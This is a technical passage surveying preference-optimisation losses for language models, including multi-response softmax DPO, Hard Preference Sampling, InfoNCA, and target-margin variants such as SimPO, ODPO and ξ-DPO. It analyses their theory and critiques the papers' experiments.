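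For positive margins, this bound places the loss only between 0 and $\log n$. Writing the loss as $-\log\sigma(\tilde m)$, where $\tilde m = -\log\sum_j e^{-m_j}$, gives a tighter result, because this soft margin lies between $m - \log(n-1)$ and $m$. The softmax loss is therefore the DPO loss applied to the hardest rejected response's margin $m$, minus an amount that depends on how many other rejected responses have margins close to $m$.

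Because of the deduction, the loss can be higher even when the margin over the hardest rejected response is larger. Suppose there are 99 rejected responses. If one has a margin of 1 and the rest have margins of 10, the loss is 0.32. If all 99 have margins of 2, the loss is 2.67.

A run that starts from the reference policy begins with all margins at zero. When all margins are close to zero, the softmax loss is approximately $\log n - \frac1n\sum_j m_j$, so training initially raises the average margin for the prompt.

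At large margins, the softmax loss is close to $\sum_j e^{-m_j}$, and so is the sum of the DPO losses on the same pairs. If margins are linear in the parameters and the data are separable, gradient descent converges to the same hard-margin direction on both losses. The multiclass version of Soudry and colleagues' theorem covers this case. That direction maximises the smallest margin across all prompts and rejected responses, rather than the smallest margin at each prompt separately.

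*Finetuning Large Language Model for Personalized Ranking* (2024) proposes direct multiple preference optimisation (DMPO), which applies the DPO loss to the preferred response's reward minus the average reward of the rejected responses. The table compares the losses on two sets of rejected responses. The preferred response has a reward of 2 in both columns, and the Plackett-Luce row assumes that the rejected responses are labelled in the order shown.

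| Loss | Rivals at 1.9 and −10 | Rivals at 1 and 1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plackett-Luce | 0.644 | 1.245 |
| Softmax | 0.644 | 0.551 |
| DPO, averaged over both pairs | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| DMPO | 0.002 | 0.313 |
| Negative hardest-response margin | −0.1 | −1 |

The softmax loss is lower for the second set, which has the larger hardest-response margin. DMPO has almost no loss on the first set, even though one rival's reward is close to that of the preferred response, because the other rival's very low reward brings down the average. The Plackett-Luce loss is also lower for the first set, because it penalises the second set for not separating its two rivals.

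### The argument for hard negatives

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS; Zou and colleagues) puts extra weight on the dispreferred responses closest in quality to the preferred one. Its rationale and most of its theory come from *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang and colleagues, 2020). Contrastive learning trains a network to map similar inputs to nearby points and dissimilar inputs to distant ones. For each input $x$, the loss compares one similar example with many "negatives", which are supposed to be dissimilar. Negatives that the network already places far from $x$ contribute little to the gradient.

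Robinson and colleagues therefore draw negatives with probabilities proportional to $e^{b\,f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}$ times their frequency in the data. Here $f$ is the network being trained, $x^-$ is a negative and $b$ controls how hard the negatives are. They prove that, as $b$ goes to infinity, the loss approaches its value for the negatives that make it largest. If the number of negatives also goes to infinity, the best network maps all inputs in a class to the same point. If the classes are equally common, these points maximise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest neighbour. This maximum is finite because all the points lie on a sphere of fixed radius.

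On image classification, the method improved accuracy over a standard contrastive baseline by 7.3 percentage points on the STL10 dataset and 3 points on CIFAR100. On CIFAR10 the improvement was slight and disappeared with many negatives. Increasing $b$ further did not always help. Training did not use class labels, so some negatives belonged to the same class as $x$, and the hardest negatives were the most likely to. When Robinson and colleagues corrected for this using true class labels, accuracy rose steadily with $b$ until it levelled off.

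*Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) also points out that the worst-case guarantees assume no negative shares the class of $x$, which an unsupervised method cannot ensure. The equivalent problem in preference data is a rejected response that people would like as much as the preferred one. The second-best of 100 responses from the same model could easily be one.

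### How HPS changes the softmax loss

HPS starts from the softmax loss. With $N = n-1$ dispreferred responses and a uniform distribution $p$ over them, the sum of their exponentiated rewards equals $N\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[e^{r_\theta(x,y)}]$, where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. HPS replaces $p$ with weights that favour high-scoring responses:

$$L_{\mathrm{HPS}} = -\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + N\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[e^{r_\theta(x,y)}\big]}, \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{\gamma\, r_{\mathrm{est}}(x,y_j)}}{\sum_k e^{\gamma\, r_{\mathrm{est}}(x,y_k)}}.$$

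The score $r_{\mathrm{est}}$ comes from the dataset or a separate reward model. At $\gamma = 0$, the weights are equal and the loss is the ordinary softmax loss. At $\gamma = 5$, a response that scores 1 point below another has 0.7% of the other's weight.

Computing this loss requires processing every response, so HPS draws a single dispreferred response from $q$ for each prompt. If that response has a margin of $m_j$, the loss becomes

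$$\log\big(1 + N e^{-m_j}\big) = -\log\sigma(m_j - \log N).$$

In practice, HPS is a pairwise method that differs from DPO in how it chooses the dispreferred response and in subtracting $\log N$ from the margin. With $N = 99$, it subtracts 4.6, so a pair with a margin of zero has a gradient weight of 0.99 instead of 0.5.

It is unclear whether the experiments included this subtraction. The paper's final formula averages over $p$ with weights that already sum to one, which cancels the factor $N$. Under that formula, the one-sample loss is the DPO loss, and only the choice of response is new.

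### From HPS to the hardest-response margin

Zou and colleagues connect HPS to margin maximisation by taking two limits. In Theorem 2, they state that as $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the HPS loss approaches the largest value it can take under any distribution over the dispreferred responses. The distribution that gives this maximum puts all its weight on the dispreferred response with the highest implicit reward, so the limiting loss is $\log(1 + Ne^{-m})$.

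Theorem 3 then lets the number of dispreferred responses go to infinity. Subtracting $\log N$ does not change which parameters minimise the loss, and gives

$$\log(1 + Ne^{-m}) - \log N = \log\Big(\frac1N + e^{-m}\Big) \longrightarrow -m.$$

The term $1/N$ comes from the preferred response in the softmax denominator and vanishes in the limit. The limiting objective equals the negative hardest-response margin, so minimising it maximises that margin.

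With $N = 99$, the limiting objective differs from the actual loss by 0.01 at a margin of zero and by 0.69 at a margin of 4.6. At larger margins, the actual loss levels off while the limiting objective keeps falling.

The DPO loss levels off as the margin $m$ grows, which matters when labels conflict. With two responses, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, whereas the limiting objective is $-m$. If 75% of annotators prefer the first response, the limiting objective averages $-0.75m + 0.25m = -0.5m$, which falls without bound as $m$ grows, while the average DPO loss has a minimum at $m \approx 1.10$. The limiting objective is also close to the "unlikelihood" baseline that Rafailov and colleagues rejected. The theorem therefore describes a property that DPO lacks and that HPS has fully only in the limit.

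The printed theorem also omits the average over prompts. The correct conclusion is that the limiting objective maximises the mean hardest-response margin, which can leave individual prompts worse off. For example, margins of 3 and −1 at two prompts score better under this objective than margins of 0.5 at both, because their mean is 1 rather than 0.5. With 99 rivals, the worst-case HPS loss is also lower for the unequal margins (3.69 against 4.11), but with one rival it is the DPO loss, which is lower for the equal margins. The claim that HPS maximises the margin for any given prompt holds only if the policy is flexible enough to optimise every prompt separately.

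### What the proof assumes

A maximum exists only if the rewards are bounded. Zou and colleagues assume that $|r_\theta|$ never exceeds some constant. In contrastive learning, the fixed sphere provides such a bound, but DPO's implicit reward has no lower bound. Without the assumption, the limiting objective has no minimiser and permits the same degenerate policies as DPO.

The weights have a more serious problem. Robinson and colleagues compute theirs from the network being trained, so infinite weighting selects the hardest negative for that network. In HPS the weights come from an external reward, $r_{\mathrm{est}}$, and infinite weighting selects the dispreferred response that scores highest on it. The proof of Theorem 2 does not distinguish this reward from the implicit reward $r_\theta$. It takes responses whose implicit reward is below the maximum by some amount, then applies that bound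 to $r_{\mathrm{est}}$ in the exponent of the weights. This step is valid if the two rewards are equal, although the conclusion requires only that the dispreferred response with the highest external score also has the highest implicit reward.

This condition can easily fail. Suppose the preferred response has an implicit reward of 2. Rejected response A has an external score of 1 and an implicit reward of 0, and rejected response B has an external score of 0.5 and an implicit reward of 1.5. B sets the hardest-response margin at 0.5, but infinite weighting selects A, whose margin is 2. Even at $\gamma = 5$, HPS samples A 92% of the time. The policy overrates B, and the ordinary softmax loss would give B 82% of the downward weight.

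External scores have the advantage that they cannot change when the policy makes a mistake. With infinite weighting, HPS would always compare the reward model's best response with its second-best. This is a reasonable training scheme, but it optimises the margin over the second-best response, which may differ from the margin over the hardest response.

The proof of Theorem 3 incorrectly replaces $\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[e^{r_\theta(x,y)}]$ with $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[r_\theta(x,y)]$, which is generally smaller. The result still holds because both expressions have the same maximum over $p$. The worst-case distribution puts all its weight on one response, and the two expressions are equal for any such distribution.

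Zou and colleagues also claim that HPS needs less data than the Plackett-Luce loss. For $M$ prompts, they bound the error in the learned parameters by a multiple of $n/\sqrt{M}$ for HPS and $n^2/\sqrt{M}$ for Plackett-Luce. But a smaller upper bound does not imply a smaller error. If the Plackett-Luce model is correct, the later choices in a ranking provide extra information about the rewards, so with enough data the Plackett-Luce loss should estimate the rewards at least as accurately as the softmax loss, which discards those choices.

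### The HPS experiments

Zou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama3-8B model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) and PKU-SafeRLHF, which contains single questions and answers with safety labels. They generated 100 responses per prompt with another model and scored them with a reward model. They trained for two epochs with $\beta = 0.1$, then evaluated each method with a different reward model, using the best of five sampled responses.

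The table gives their results for models tested on the same dataset they were trained on. The margins leave out the factor $\beta$.

| Training loss | HH-RLHF margin | HH-RLHF reward score | PKU-SafeRLHF margin | PKU-SafeRLHF reward score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plackett-Luce | −0.795 | 0.430 | −6.852 | 0.412 |
| Pairwise DPO | 0.349 | 0.431 | −5.441 | 0.417 |
| HPS | 2.723 | 0.430 | −5.359 | 0.407 |

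On HH-RLHF, HPS produced a much larger margin than pairwise DPO, but the reward scores were almost identical. The HPS margin is 0.272 on the scale of the DPO loss, which gives a predicted preference of 57%, compared with 51% for pairwise DPO. Both margins are far below $\log 100 = 4.6$, the width of the log-sum-exp bound, so the test results are far from the range where the softmax loss resembles a margin loss.

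On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin was only 0.08 higher than with pairwise DPO, and the reward score was lower. All three margins were strongly negative, so the trained policies' implicit rewards favoured the dispreferred responses on average. The training data appears to be the cause, because a model trained with HPS on HH-RLHF had a margin of 5.725 when tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. The paper does not explain the difference.

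The large gain on HH-RLHF also depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the margins were −0.146 for HPS and −0.206 for pairwise DPO, and at $\beta = 1$ HPS did slightly worse than DPO (−0.316 against −0.308). At $\beta = 0.1$, where HPS had its large advantage, it also moved further from the reference policy than DPO did, with a KL divergence of 11.8 against 8.5 on preferred test responses. Part of the larger margin may therefore reflect a larger overall change in the policy.

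Two features of the set-up make it difficult to attribute the gain to hard responses. HPS increased $\gamma$ from −5 to 5 during training, in steps every 20% of the run. A negative $\gamma$ favours the lowest-scoring responses, so training began with easy comparisons and reached the hard ones only later. This schedule is also far from the infinite weighting in the theorem. Pairwise DPO paired the best response with the worst, the easiest comparison available. The paper does not include a run with $\gamma$ fixed at zero, which would have shown how much of the gain comes simply from using other responses.

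HPS's margin on HH-RLHF grew much more than pairwise DPO's as the number of responses per prompt increased. With 5 responses, the margins were 0.600 for HPS and 0.166 for DPO. HPS's margin rose to 0.822 with 20 responses, 1.645 with 50 and 2.723 with 100, while DPO's rose only to 0.349. Training took 64 hours with HPS, 63 hours with pairwise DPO and 168 hours with the Plackett-Luce loss.

A language model judge also preferred HPS to pairwise DPO. On HH-RLHF, HPS won 58.7% of comparisons and lost 13.6%, and on PKU-SafeRLHF it won 56.1% and lost 11.2%. In a study with 20 human raters and 30 prompts, HPS scored 3.93 out of 5 and pairwise DPO scored 3.82, but the study reported no error margins. The judge's win rates are similar on the two datasets even though the reward margin barely improved on one of them, so something other than the measured margin probably explains much of the judge's preference.

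### Separating the loss from the extra responses

Other studies compared multi-response losses with DPO trained on the same responses. Chen, Tan and colleagues trained language models to recommend a book, film or music artist from a list of candidates. The preferred response was the item the user chose next, and the rejected responses were random items from the list. The table shows how often the model picked the correct item.

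| Training loss | LastFM (music) | MovieLens (films) | Goodreads (books) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, one rival | 63.4% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| DPO, three rivals in separate pairs | 64.1% | 49.5% | 66.3% |
| Softmax-DPO, three rivals | 64.8% | 52.6% | 66.6% |

Softmax-DPO was the most accurate on all three datasets. On Goodreads, most of the gain came from adding rejected items, and 0.3 percentage points came from changing the loss. On MovieLens, the entire gain came from changing the loss. On LastFM, accuracy continued to improve as the number of rejected items rose from 1 to 15. Softmax-DPO takes less compute than training on separate pairs, because it processes the preferred item once instead of once per rejected item.

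Random rivals work in this setting because a user's actual choice is usually a better recommendation than a random item. Softmax-DPO uses no external scores, so its emphasis on hard rivals comes entirely from the weights $\omega_j$.

### Scores instead of a single winner

In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) show that a softmax loss need not push margins to infinity. Their loss, InfoNCA, uses a numerical score $s_i$ for each response, including the dispreferred ones:

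$$L_{\mathrm{InfoNCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_i/\alpha}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\alpha}}\,\log\frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_k e^{r_k}}.$$

The first fraction is a soft label that divides a total weight of 1 among the responses, and $\alpha$ controls how evenly it does so. The loss is lowest when the two fractions are equal for every response, which requires $r_i = s_i/\alpha + C(x)$ for some function $C$ of the prompt. The optimal margin between two responses is therefore $(s_i - s_j)/\alpha$.

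If the best response has a score of 8, the second-best has a score of 7 and $\alpha$ is 1, the optimal reward margin over the hardest rejected response is 1. Raising this margin to 3 would increase the loss if the other reward differences were already optimal.

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the best response gets all the target probability, and InfoNCA becomes the ordinary softmax loss, which is DPO when there are two responses. In this limit the loss has no finite optimum, just as DPO has none when every label on a pair agrees. Whether a finite optimum exists therefore depends on the labels as well as the form of the loss.

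Chen, He and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and tested it on MT-bench, where GPT-4 rates answers out of 10. InfoNCA scored 7.38 with two responses per prompt, 7.59 with three and 7.63 with all four. DPO scored 7.34 when it paired the best response with one of the others at random, 7.22 when it paired the best with each of the other three, and 7.38 when it used all six possible pairs.

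In human evaluations against DPO with one random rival, InfoNCA had a win rate of 56.9% and DPO with three pairs per prompt had 58.1%. The MT-bench results favour using the scores, but the human comparisons suggest that pairing the best response with every rival can do about as well.

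## Losses with a built-in target margin

InfoNCA has a finite optimum because numerical scores determine how far apart the rewards should be. A pairwise loss can be given a similar target by subtracting a number $\gamma$, the target margin, from the reward margin, as in several successors to DPO. The effect of $\gamma$ depends on the shape of the loss, and in a logistic loss it does not stop margins from growing.

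### One form for pairwise losses

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference training as binary classification. Each pair is an example to classify and the margin is the classifier's output, so any suitable classification loss gives a preference loss. Let $s(x,y)$ be the score that a method assigns to a response, which in DPO is the implicit reward, and let $m = s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)$. With a target, the family is

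$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[f(m - \gamma)\big],$$

where $f$ is a decreasing function or a square. Tang and colleagues require the loss to fall as the margin rises from zero, so that training starts in the right direction. They also extend the equivalence between DPO and RLHF to this family. The policy that minimises the loss is the one RLHF would produce from a reward model trained with the same $f$, provided that a minimiser exists and the policy class contains it.

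| Loss | Formula | Best margin for unanimous labels | Effect of the gradient beyond the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO if $\gamma = 0$) | $\log(1+e^{\gamma-m})$ | No finite optimum | Keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |
| Exponential | $e^{\gamma-m}$ | No finite optimum | Keeps raising the margin, ever more weakly |
| Hinge (SLiC-HF) | $\max(0,\gamma-m)$ | Any margin of at least $\gamma$ | None |
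| Squared (IPO) | $(m-\gamma)^2$ | Exactly $\gamma$ | Lowers the margin |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\gamma-m)^2$ | Any margin of at least $\gamma$ | None |

SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback) dates from 2023. Tang and colleagues write it with implicit rewards and leave out its supervised term. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) instead lists SLiC-HF's score as the plain log-probability, with a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy. For IPO, Tang and colleagues use a target of 1 instead of the 1/2 in the earlier derivation. This change only rescales the coefficient.

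The target is not always an extra hyperparameter. In the exponential loss, $e^{\gamma-m} = e^{\gamma}e^{-m}$, so the target multiplies the whole loss by a constant and acts like a higher learning rate. In the hinge loss, with $m = \beta h$,

$$\max(0,\gamma-\beta h) = \gamma\,\max\big(0,\,1-\tfrac{\beta}{\gamma}h\big),$$

so doubling the target has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. The same is true of both quadratic losses. Only in the logistic loss do $\beta$ and $\gamma$ have separate effects.

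### Targets when annotators disagree

Suppose again that a proportion $p$ of annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and let $m$ be the score of $y_1$ minus the score of $y_2$. The effect of a target in the logistic loss depends on whether and how the target changes when an annotator picks $y_2$.

One possibility is that the target belongs to the two responses, for instance because a rating puts $y_1$ ahead by $\gamma$. It then changes sign when the label does, and the average loss is

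$$L(m) = -p\log\sigma(m-\gamma) - (1-p)\log\sigma(\gamma-m), \qquad L'(m) = \sigma(m-\gamma) - p.$$

The minimum is at

$$m^* = \gamma + \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is DPO's optimal margin plus the target.

The other possibility is that the loss demands the same $\gamma$ in favour of whichever response the annotator chose. The two kinds of label then pull towards opposite targets:

$$L'(m) = -p\,\sigma(\gamma-m) + (1-p)\,\sigma(\gamma+m).$$

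Setting this to zero gives a quadratic equation in $e^m$, with the solution

$$e^{m^*} = \frac{2p-1+\sqrt{(2p-1)^2+4p(1-p)e^{-2\gamma}}}{2(1-p)e^{-\gamma}}.$$

The simple formula therefore does not hold for a constant target. If annotators split evenly, the best margin is zero whatever $\gamma$ is. If a clear majority prefers one response and $\gamma$ is large, the best margin is close to $\gamma + \log\frac{2p-1}{1-p}$.

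The same calculation for the squared loss gives a best margin of $\gamma(2p-1)$. For the hinge loss, the slope between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$ is $1-2p$, which is negative for any majority in favour of $y_1$. Above $\gamma$, the slope is $1-p$, which is positive unless the majority is unanimous. The best margin is therefore $\gamma$ for every majority short of unanimity. The table shows the best margins for $\gamma = 1$.

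| Annotators preferring the first response | DPO, no target | Logistic, target reverses with the label | Logistic, constant target | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.10 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.20 | 3.10 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.60 | 5.59 | 0.98 | 1 |

A constant target margin in the logistic loss makes majorities look larger than they are. When 75% of annotators agree, the optimal margin is 1.78, which would correspond to 86% agreement under Bradley-Terry. With the hinge loss, the optimal margin is the same whether 55% or 99% of annotators agree.

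### Targets on separable data

On separable data with linear margins, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the hard-margin direction with or without a target $\gamma$. At large margins, pair $i$ has a weight of $\sigma(\gamma-m_i) \approx e^{\gamma}e^{-m_i}$, so the target only multiplies the weight by a constant, as the fixed offsets discussed earlier do. The limit is also the same if different pairs have different fixed targets.

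The path does change. For a single pair under the constant-gradient model used earlier, the margin grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma(\gamma-m)$. Integrating from zero gives

$$m + e^{-\gamma}(e^m-1) = \eta\beta^2J^2n.$$

Without a target, the margin is 2.2 when the right-hand side is 10, 4.6 when it is 100, and 6.9 when it is 1,000. With a target of 3, the corresponding margins are 4.7, 7.5 and 9.9. Late in training, the target adds its own value to the margin.

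With several pairs, a target first delays the turn towards the hard-margin direction and then speeds it up. In the earlier two-pair example, the ratio $b/a$ starts at 2 and ends at 0.5. When the learning rate times the number of steps is 1, the ratio is 1.48 without a target and 1.64 with a target of 3, because both pairs keep weights near 1 until their margins approach 3. When the product is 10, the ratio is 0.83 without the target and 0.70 with it. By then the target has the same effect as a learning rate about 20 times as high.

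With the hinge loss, by contrast, training stops once every pair reaches the target. Only pairs below the target contribute to the update, each adding its full vector $z_i$. While any pair remains below the target, each step moves the parameter vector $w$ at least a fixed distance along the hard-margin direction, so its length must grow at least in proportion to the number of steps $n$. But pairs below the target satisfy $w \cdot z_i < \gamma$, which limits how much each step can add to the squared length, so the length can grow only like $\sqrt n$. These bounds conflict once $n$ is large enough, so all pairs must reach the target after finitely many steps.

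The hinge loss alone does not always find the hyperplane with the largest margin on separable data, although Tang and colleagues say it does. The loss is zero for any parameters that meet all the targets. A support vector machine finds the largest-margin hyperplane because it also minimises the length of the parameter vector. Suppose two pairs have feature differences of (1, 0) and (2, 3), with $\beta = 1$ and a target of 1. Starting from zero with very small steps, training moves along their sum, (3, 3), until the second pair reaches its target at (0.2, 0.2). It then follows only the first pair and stops at (1, 0.2), whereas the largest-margin direction is (1, 0). Doubling the target doubles the endpoint to (2, 0.4), which changes the length of the final parameter vector but not its direction.

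### Offsets from rated quality

A single target for every pair ignores the fact that some preferred responses are much better than their rivals and others only slightly. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, propose ODPO, which gives each pair its own target:

$$L_{\mathrm{ODPO}} = -\log\sigma(m-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \alpha\, f\big(q(x,y_w)-q(x,y_l)\big).$$

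Here $q$ is a quality score from a classifier, a reward model or human ratings, $f$ is an increasing function (unrelated to the loss function $f$ above) and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset. At $\alpha = 0$ the loss is the same as DPO's.

"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" (ODPO) derives its loss by adding independent Gumbel noise to the implicit rewards of both responses. The probability that the preferred response's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than the offset $\Delta$ is $\sigma(m-\Delta)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two rewards before noise is added. With $\Delta = 0$, this is the Bradley-Terry model. For two responses, if $\Delta$ is never negative, the loss is the same as the softmax-margin loss of Gimpel and Smith (2010), which adds a penalty to each wrong answer's score so that worse mistakes need a wider margin. ODPO also allows negative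 offsets, which occur when an annotator prefers the response with the lower score.

Amini and colleagues motivate the offset by saying that Bradley-Terry gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. Within the model, though, the probability determines the reward difference, so enough labels per pair would reveal both. What the scores add can be worked out when $f(u) = u$. The offset then reverses with the label, so the best margin is $\Delta$ plus the log-odds, and under Bradley-Terry the optimal policy is

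$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r^*(x,y)+\alpha q(x,y))/\beta}.$$

If the quality score is the true reward, the exponent is $(1+\alpha)r^*/\beta$. With unlimited data, ODPO with perfect scores is therefore equivalent to DPO with $\beta$ divided by $1+\alpha$, because the offset counts the same preference twice. The offset could help when there are few labels per pair, since the scores then contain information that the labels lack.

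The experiments rightly compare reward and KL divergence together, because an effective reduction in $\beta$ would raise reward only by increasing divergence. Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and identified the runs on the Pareto front, those for which no other run had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. ODPO produced 100%, 66% and 100% of these runs with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 pairs. In a second task, avoiding toxic text, it produced all of them with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs and 57% with 10,000. These shares favour ODPO but do not show how large its advantage is, and they give mixed support to the claim that offsets help most when data are scarce. On a summarisation task, with offsets from human ratings, ODPO on average beat human-written summaries more often than DPO did.

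### SimPO's constant target

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen introduced in 2024, uses one target for all pairs and changes the score as well:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-\gamma\big).$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, each divided by the response's number of tokens. SimPO has no reference policy, so it needs only one model in memory. Without a reference policy, however, total log-probabilities would favour short responses. If every token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token response totals −100 and a 200-token response totals −200, but both average −1 per token.

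Because log-probabilities averaged per token are small, SimPO needs a much larger $\beta$ than DPO, typically between 2 and 10. At $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, a pair reaches the target margin when the preferred response's average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher than the other response's, which makes its tokens about 1.65 times as probable on average.

SimPO's target is constant, so the table above gives its best margin when annotators disagree. When labels are unanimous, the loss has no finite optimum, and a pair exactly at the target still has a gradient weight of 0.5. The hard-margin theorem applies less directly to SimPO than to DPO. SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length, so in a log-linear policy the normaliser cancels between two responses only if they are equally long. If their lengths differ, the margin is not linear in the parameters, and the theorem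 applies only to a linear approximation.

In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that SimPO's target margin is hard to choose. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with targets of 6, 3 and 1. On "low-gap" data, where the two responses are close in quality, the win rates were 3.2%, 46.9% and 49.5%. On "high-gap" data, they were 31.5%, 30.7% and 30.2%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the right target depends on the data. However, they also changed $\beta$, using 2 for the low-gap data and 10 for the high-gap data, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the data. A target of 6 meant a log-probability gap of 3 per token on the low-gap data but only 0.6 on the high-gap data.

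AlphaDPO (2025) addresses this difficulty by adapting SimPO's target to each pair, but it still needs a starting value for $\gamma$, adds a hyperparameter and brings back the reference model. Fan and colleagues instead replace the loss.

### ξ-DPO and the distance to a target

To derive ξ-DPO, Fan and colleagues first replace SimPO's logistic loss with the squared distance between the margin and $\gamma$. This gives ξ-DPO a different objective from SimPO, although they call the change an equivalent transformation because the logit function, which turns a probability into a margin, is increasing. An increasing function preserves the order of individual margins but can change which policy minimises an average loss. If 75% of labels favour one response and the target is 1, the best margin is 1.78 under the logistic loss and 0.5 under the squared loss. If the labels are unanimous, only the squared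 loss has a finite optimum.

The next step removes $\beta$. ξ-DPO divides the difference between the two per-token averages by the size of their sum, which gives the ratio margin

$$d = \frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}.$$

Log-probabilities are never positive, so the ratio margin $d$ lies between −1 and 1. Multiplying both average log-probabilities by $\beta$ would not change $d$. The same absolute gap has a larger effect on $d$ when both responses are more probable. For example, averages of −0.5 and −1.0 give a ratio margin of 0.33, while −1.5 and −2.0 give 0.14.

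The loss is

$$L_{\xi} = \big[\mathrm{LeakyReLU}(\xi-d)\big]^2,$$

where $\xi$ is the target. The LeakyReLU function leaves positive inputs unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant. Pairs below the target thus get the ordinary squared loss, and pairs above it get almost no gradient. During training, Fan and colleagues treat the denominator of $d$ as a constant. Each pair's update then points in the same direction as SimPO's, with a different weight, but the combined update is no longer the exact gradient of the printed loss.

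Before training, they compute $d$ for every pair under the initial model and set $\xi$ to a high percentile of these values. They use the 95th percentile for data labelled by a strong reward model, which they class as low-gap, and the 99.9th for data labelled by a weaker one, classed as high-gap. The resulting targets for the four datasets range from 0.28 to 0.90. To meet a target of $\xi = 0.35$, the dispreferred response's average log-probability must be about 2.1 times as negative as the preferred one's, and a target of 0.90 requires it to be 19 times as negative.

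The table compares ξ-DPO with other methods on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges each method's responses against a baseline model's. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers, followed by the raw win rate.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama3-8B | 24.0 / 23.6 | 40.2 / 38.1 | 43.8 / 38.0 | 46.6 / 38.1 | 47.1 / 39.1 |
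| Llama3-8B, stronger labels | 24.0 / 23.6 | 51.9 / 50.8 | 55.6 / 49.6 | 58.7 / 51.1 | 57.5 / 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.0 / 15.4 | 20.3 / 17.9 | 30.2 / 32.1 | 32.3 / 32.6 | 33.2 / 36.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 48.7 / 36.5 | 70.4 / 66.9 | 72.4 / 65.0 | 73.4 / 66.1 | 75.4 / 67.5 |

ξ-DPO beats SimPO on all four models, by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points with length control and 0.9 to 4.4 without. The comparison has no error margins, so the smaller differences may be noise. On a task with checkable answers, writing database queries, ξ-DPO got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7%, both far above the 51.0% before preference training. SimPO used its original settings there, without new tuning.

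An ablation shows that LeakyReLU is the most important part of the loss. Without it, the squared loss also pulls back pairs that have passed the target, and the length-controlled win rate on the Llama3 model with stronger labels fell from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% measured before any preference training. With an ordinary ReLU, which makes the loss a truncated quadratic and gives pairs beyond the target no gradient, the win rate was 57.2%. The success of ξ-DPO is therefore evidence for a minimum margin and against minimising the distance to a target from both sides, at least with this ratio margin. IPO also pulls margins back, but it reached 40.6% on the same model.

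The data alone do not determine $\xi$, because the distribution of $d$ does not show which percentile to use. The 95th percentiles are 0.35 and 0.28 for the two "low-gap" datasets, and 0.33 and 0.23 for the two "high-gap" ones. Choosing the percentile requires knowing how strong the labelling model was, and a wrong choice can substantially lower the win rate. Using the 99.9th percentile on the Llama3 data with stronger labels reduced the win rate to 19.2% and made the model repeat itself. On the Mistral data, using the 95th percentile reduced the win rate from 33.2% to 29.3%.

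### When two losses count as the same

With so many variants, it would help to have a test for whether a new loss is really new. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, proposes one. It builds each loss from a margin by adding terms, multiplying by weights and applying a final function. A loss is reducible to a standard form if it meets three conditions:

- Every added term is a difference between scores of the two responses. Margins around any cycle of three responses then sum to zero.
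- The weight depends only on the prompt, and not on which pair is being compared.
- The final function is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

Two reducible losses are equivalent if they have the same standard form. Otherwise the algorithm looks for a counterexample that proves a loss irreducible.

Gaikwad finds that 25 of 33 methods are reducible, with 14 distinct forms. Ten share a form with DPO, including DPO with label smoothing and two methods derived from game theory, SPPO and Nash-MD. SimPO and ORPO, which compares odds instead of probabilities, share another form. IPO and its online version share a third, and SLiC-HF has its own.

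GRPO is one of the methods that Gaikwad finds distinct. It samples a group of responses and divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their normalised difference is 2.0. Adding responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that difference to about 0.9. KTO, which can learn from single responses labelled good or bad, is distinct because its weights vary between pairs. Three more methods, including standard RLHF with reinforcement learning, count as irreducible only because they do not use pairwise margins over whole responses.

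The test's notion of equivalence is weak, since two losses only have to agree on which response is better, not by how much. Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent losses can have different gradients and lead to different parameters, but says they share a global optimum. Label smoothing is a counterexample, because it gives DPO a finite optimum on unanimous labels.

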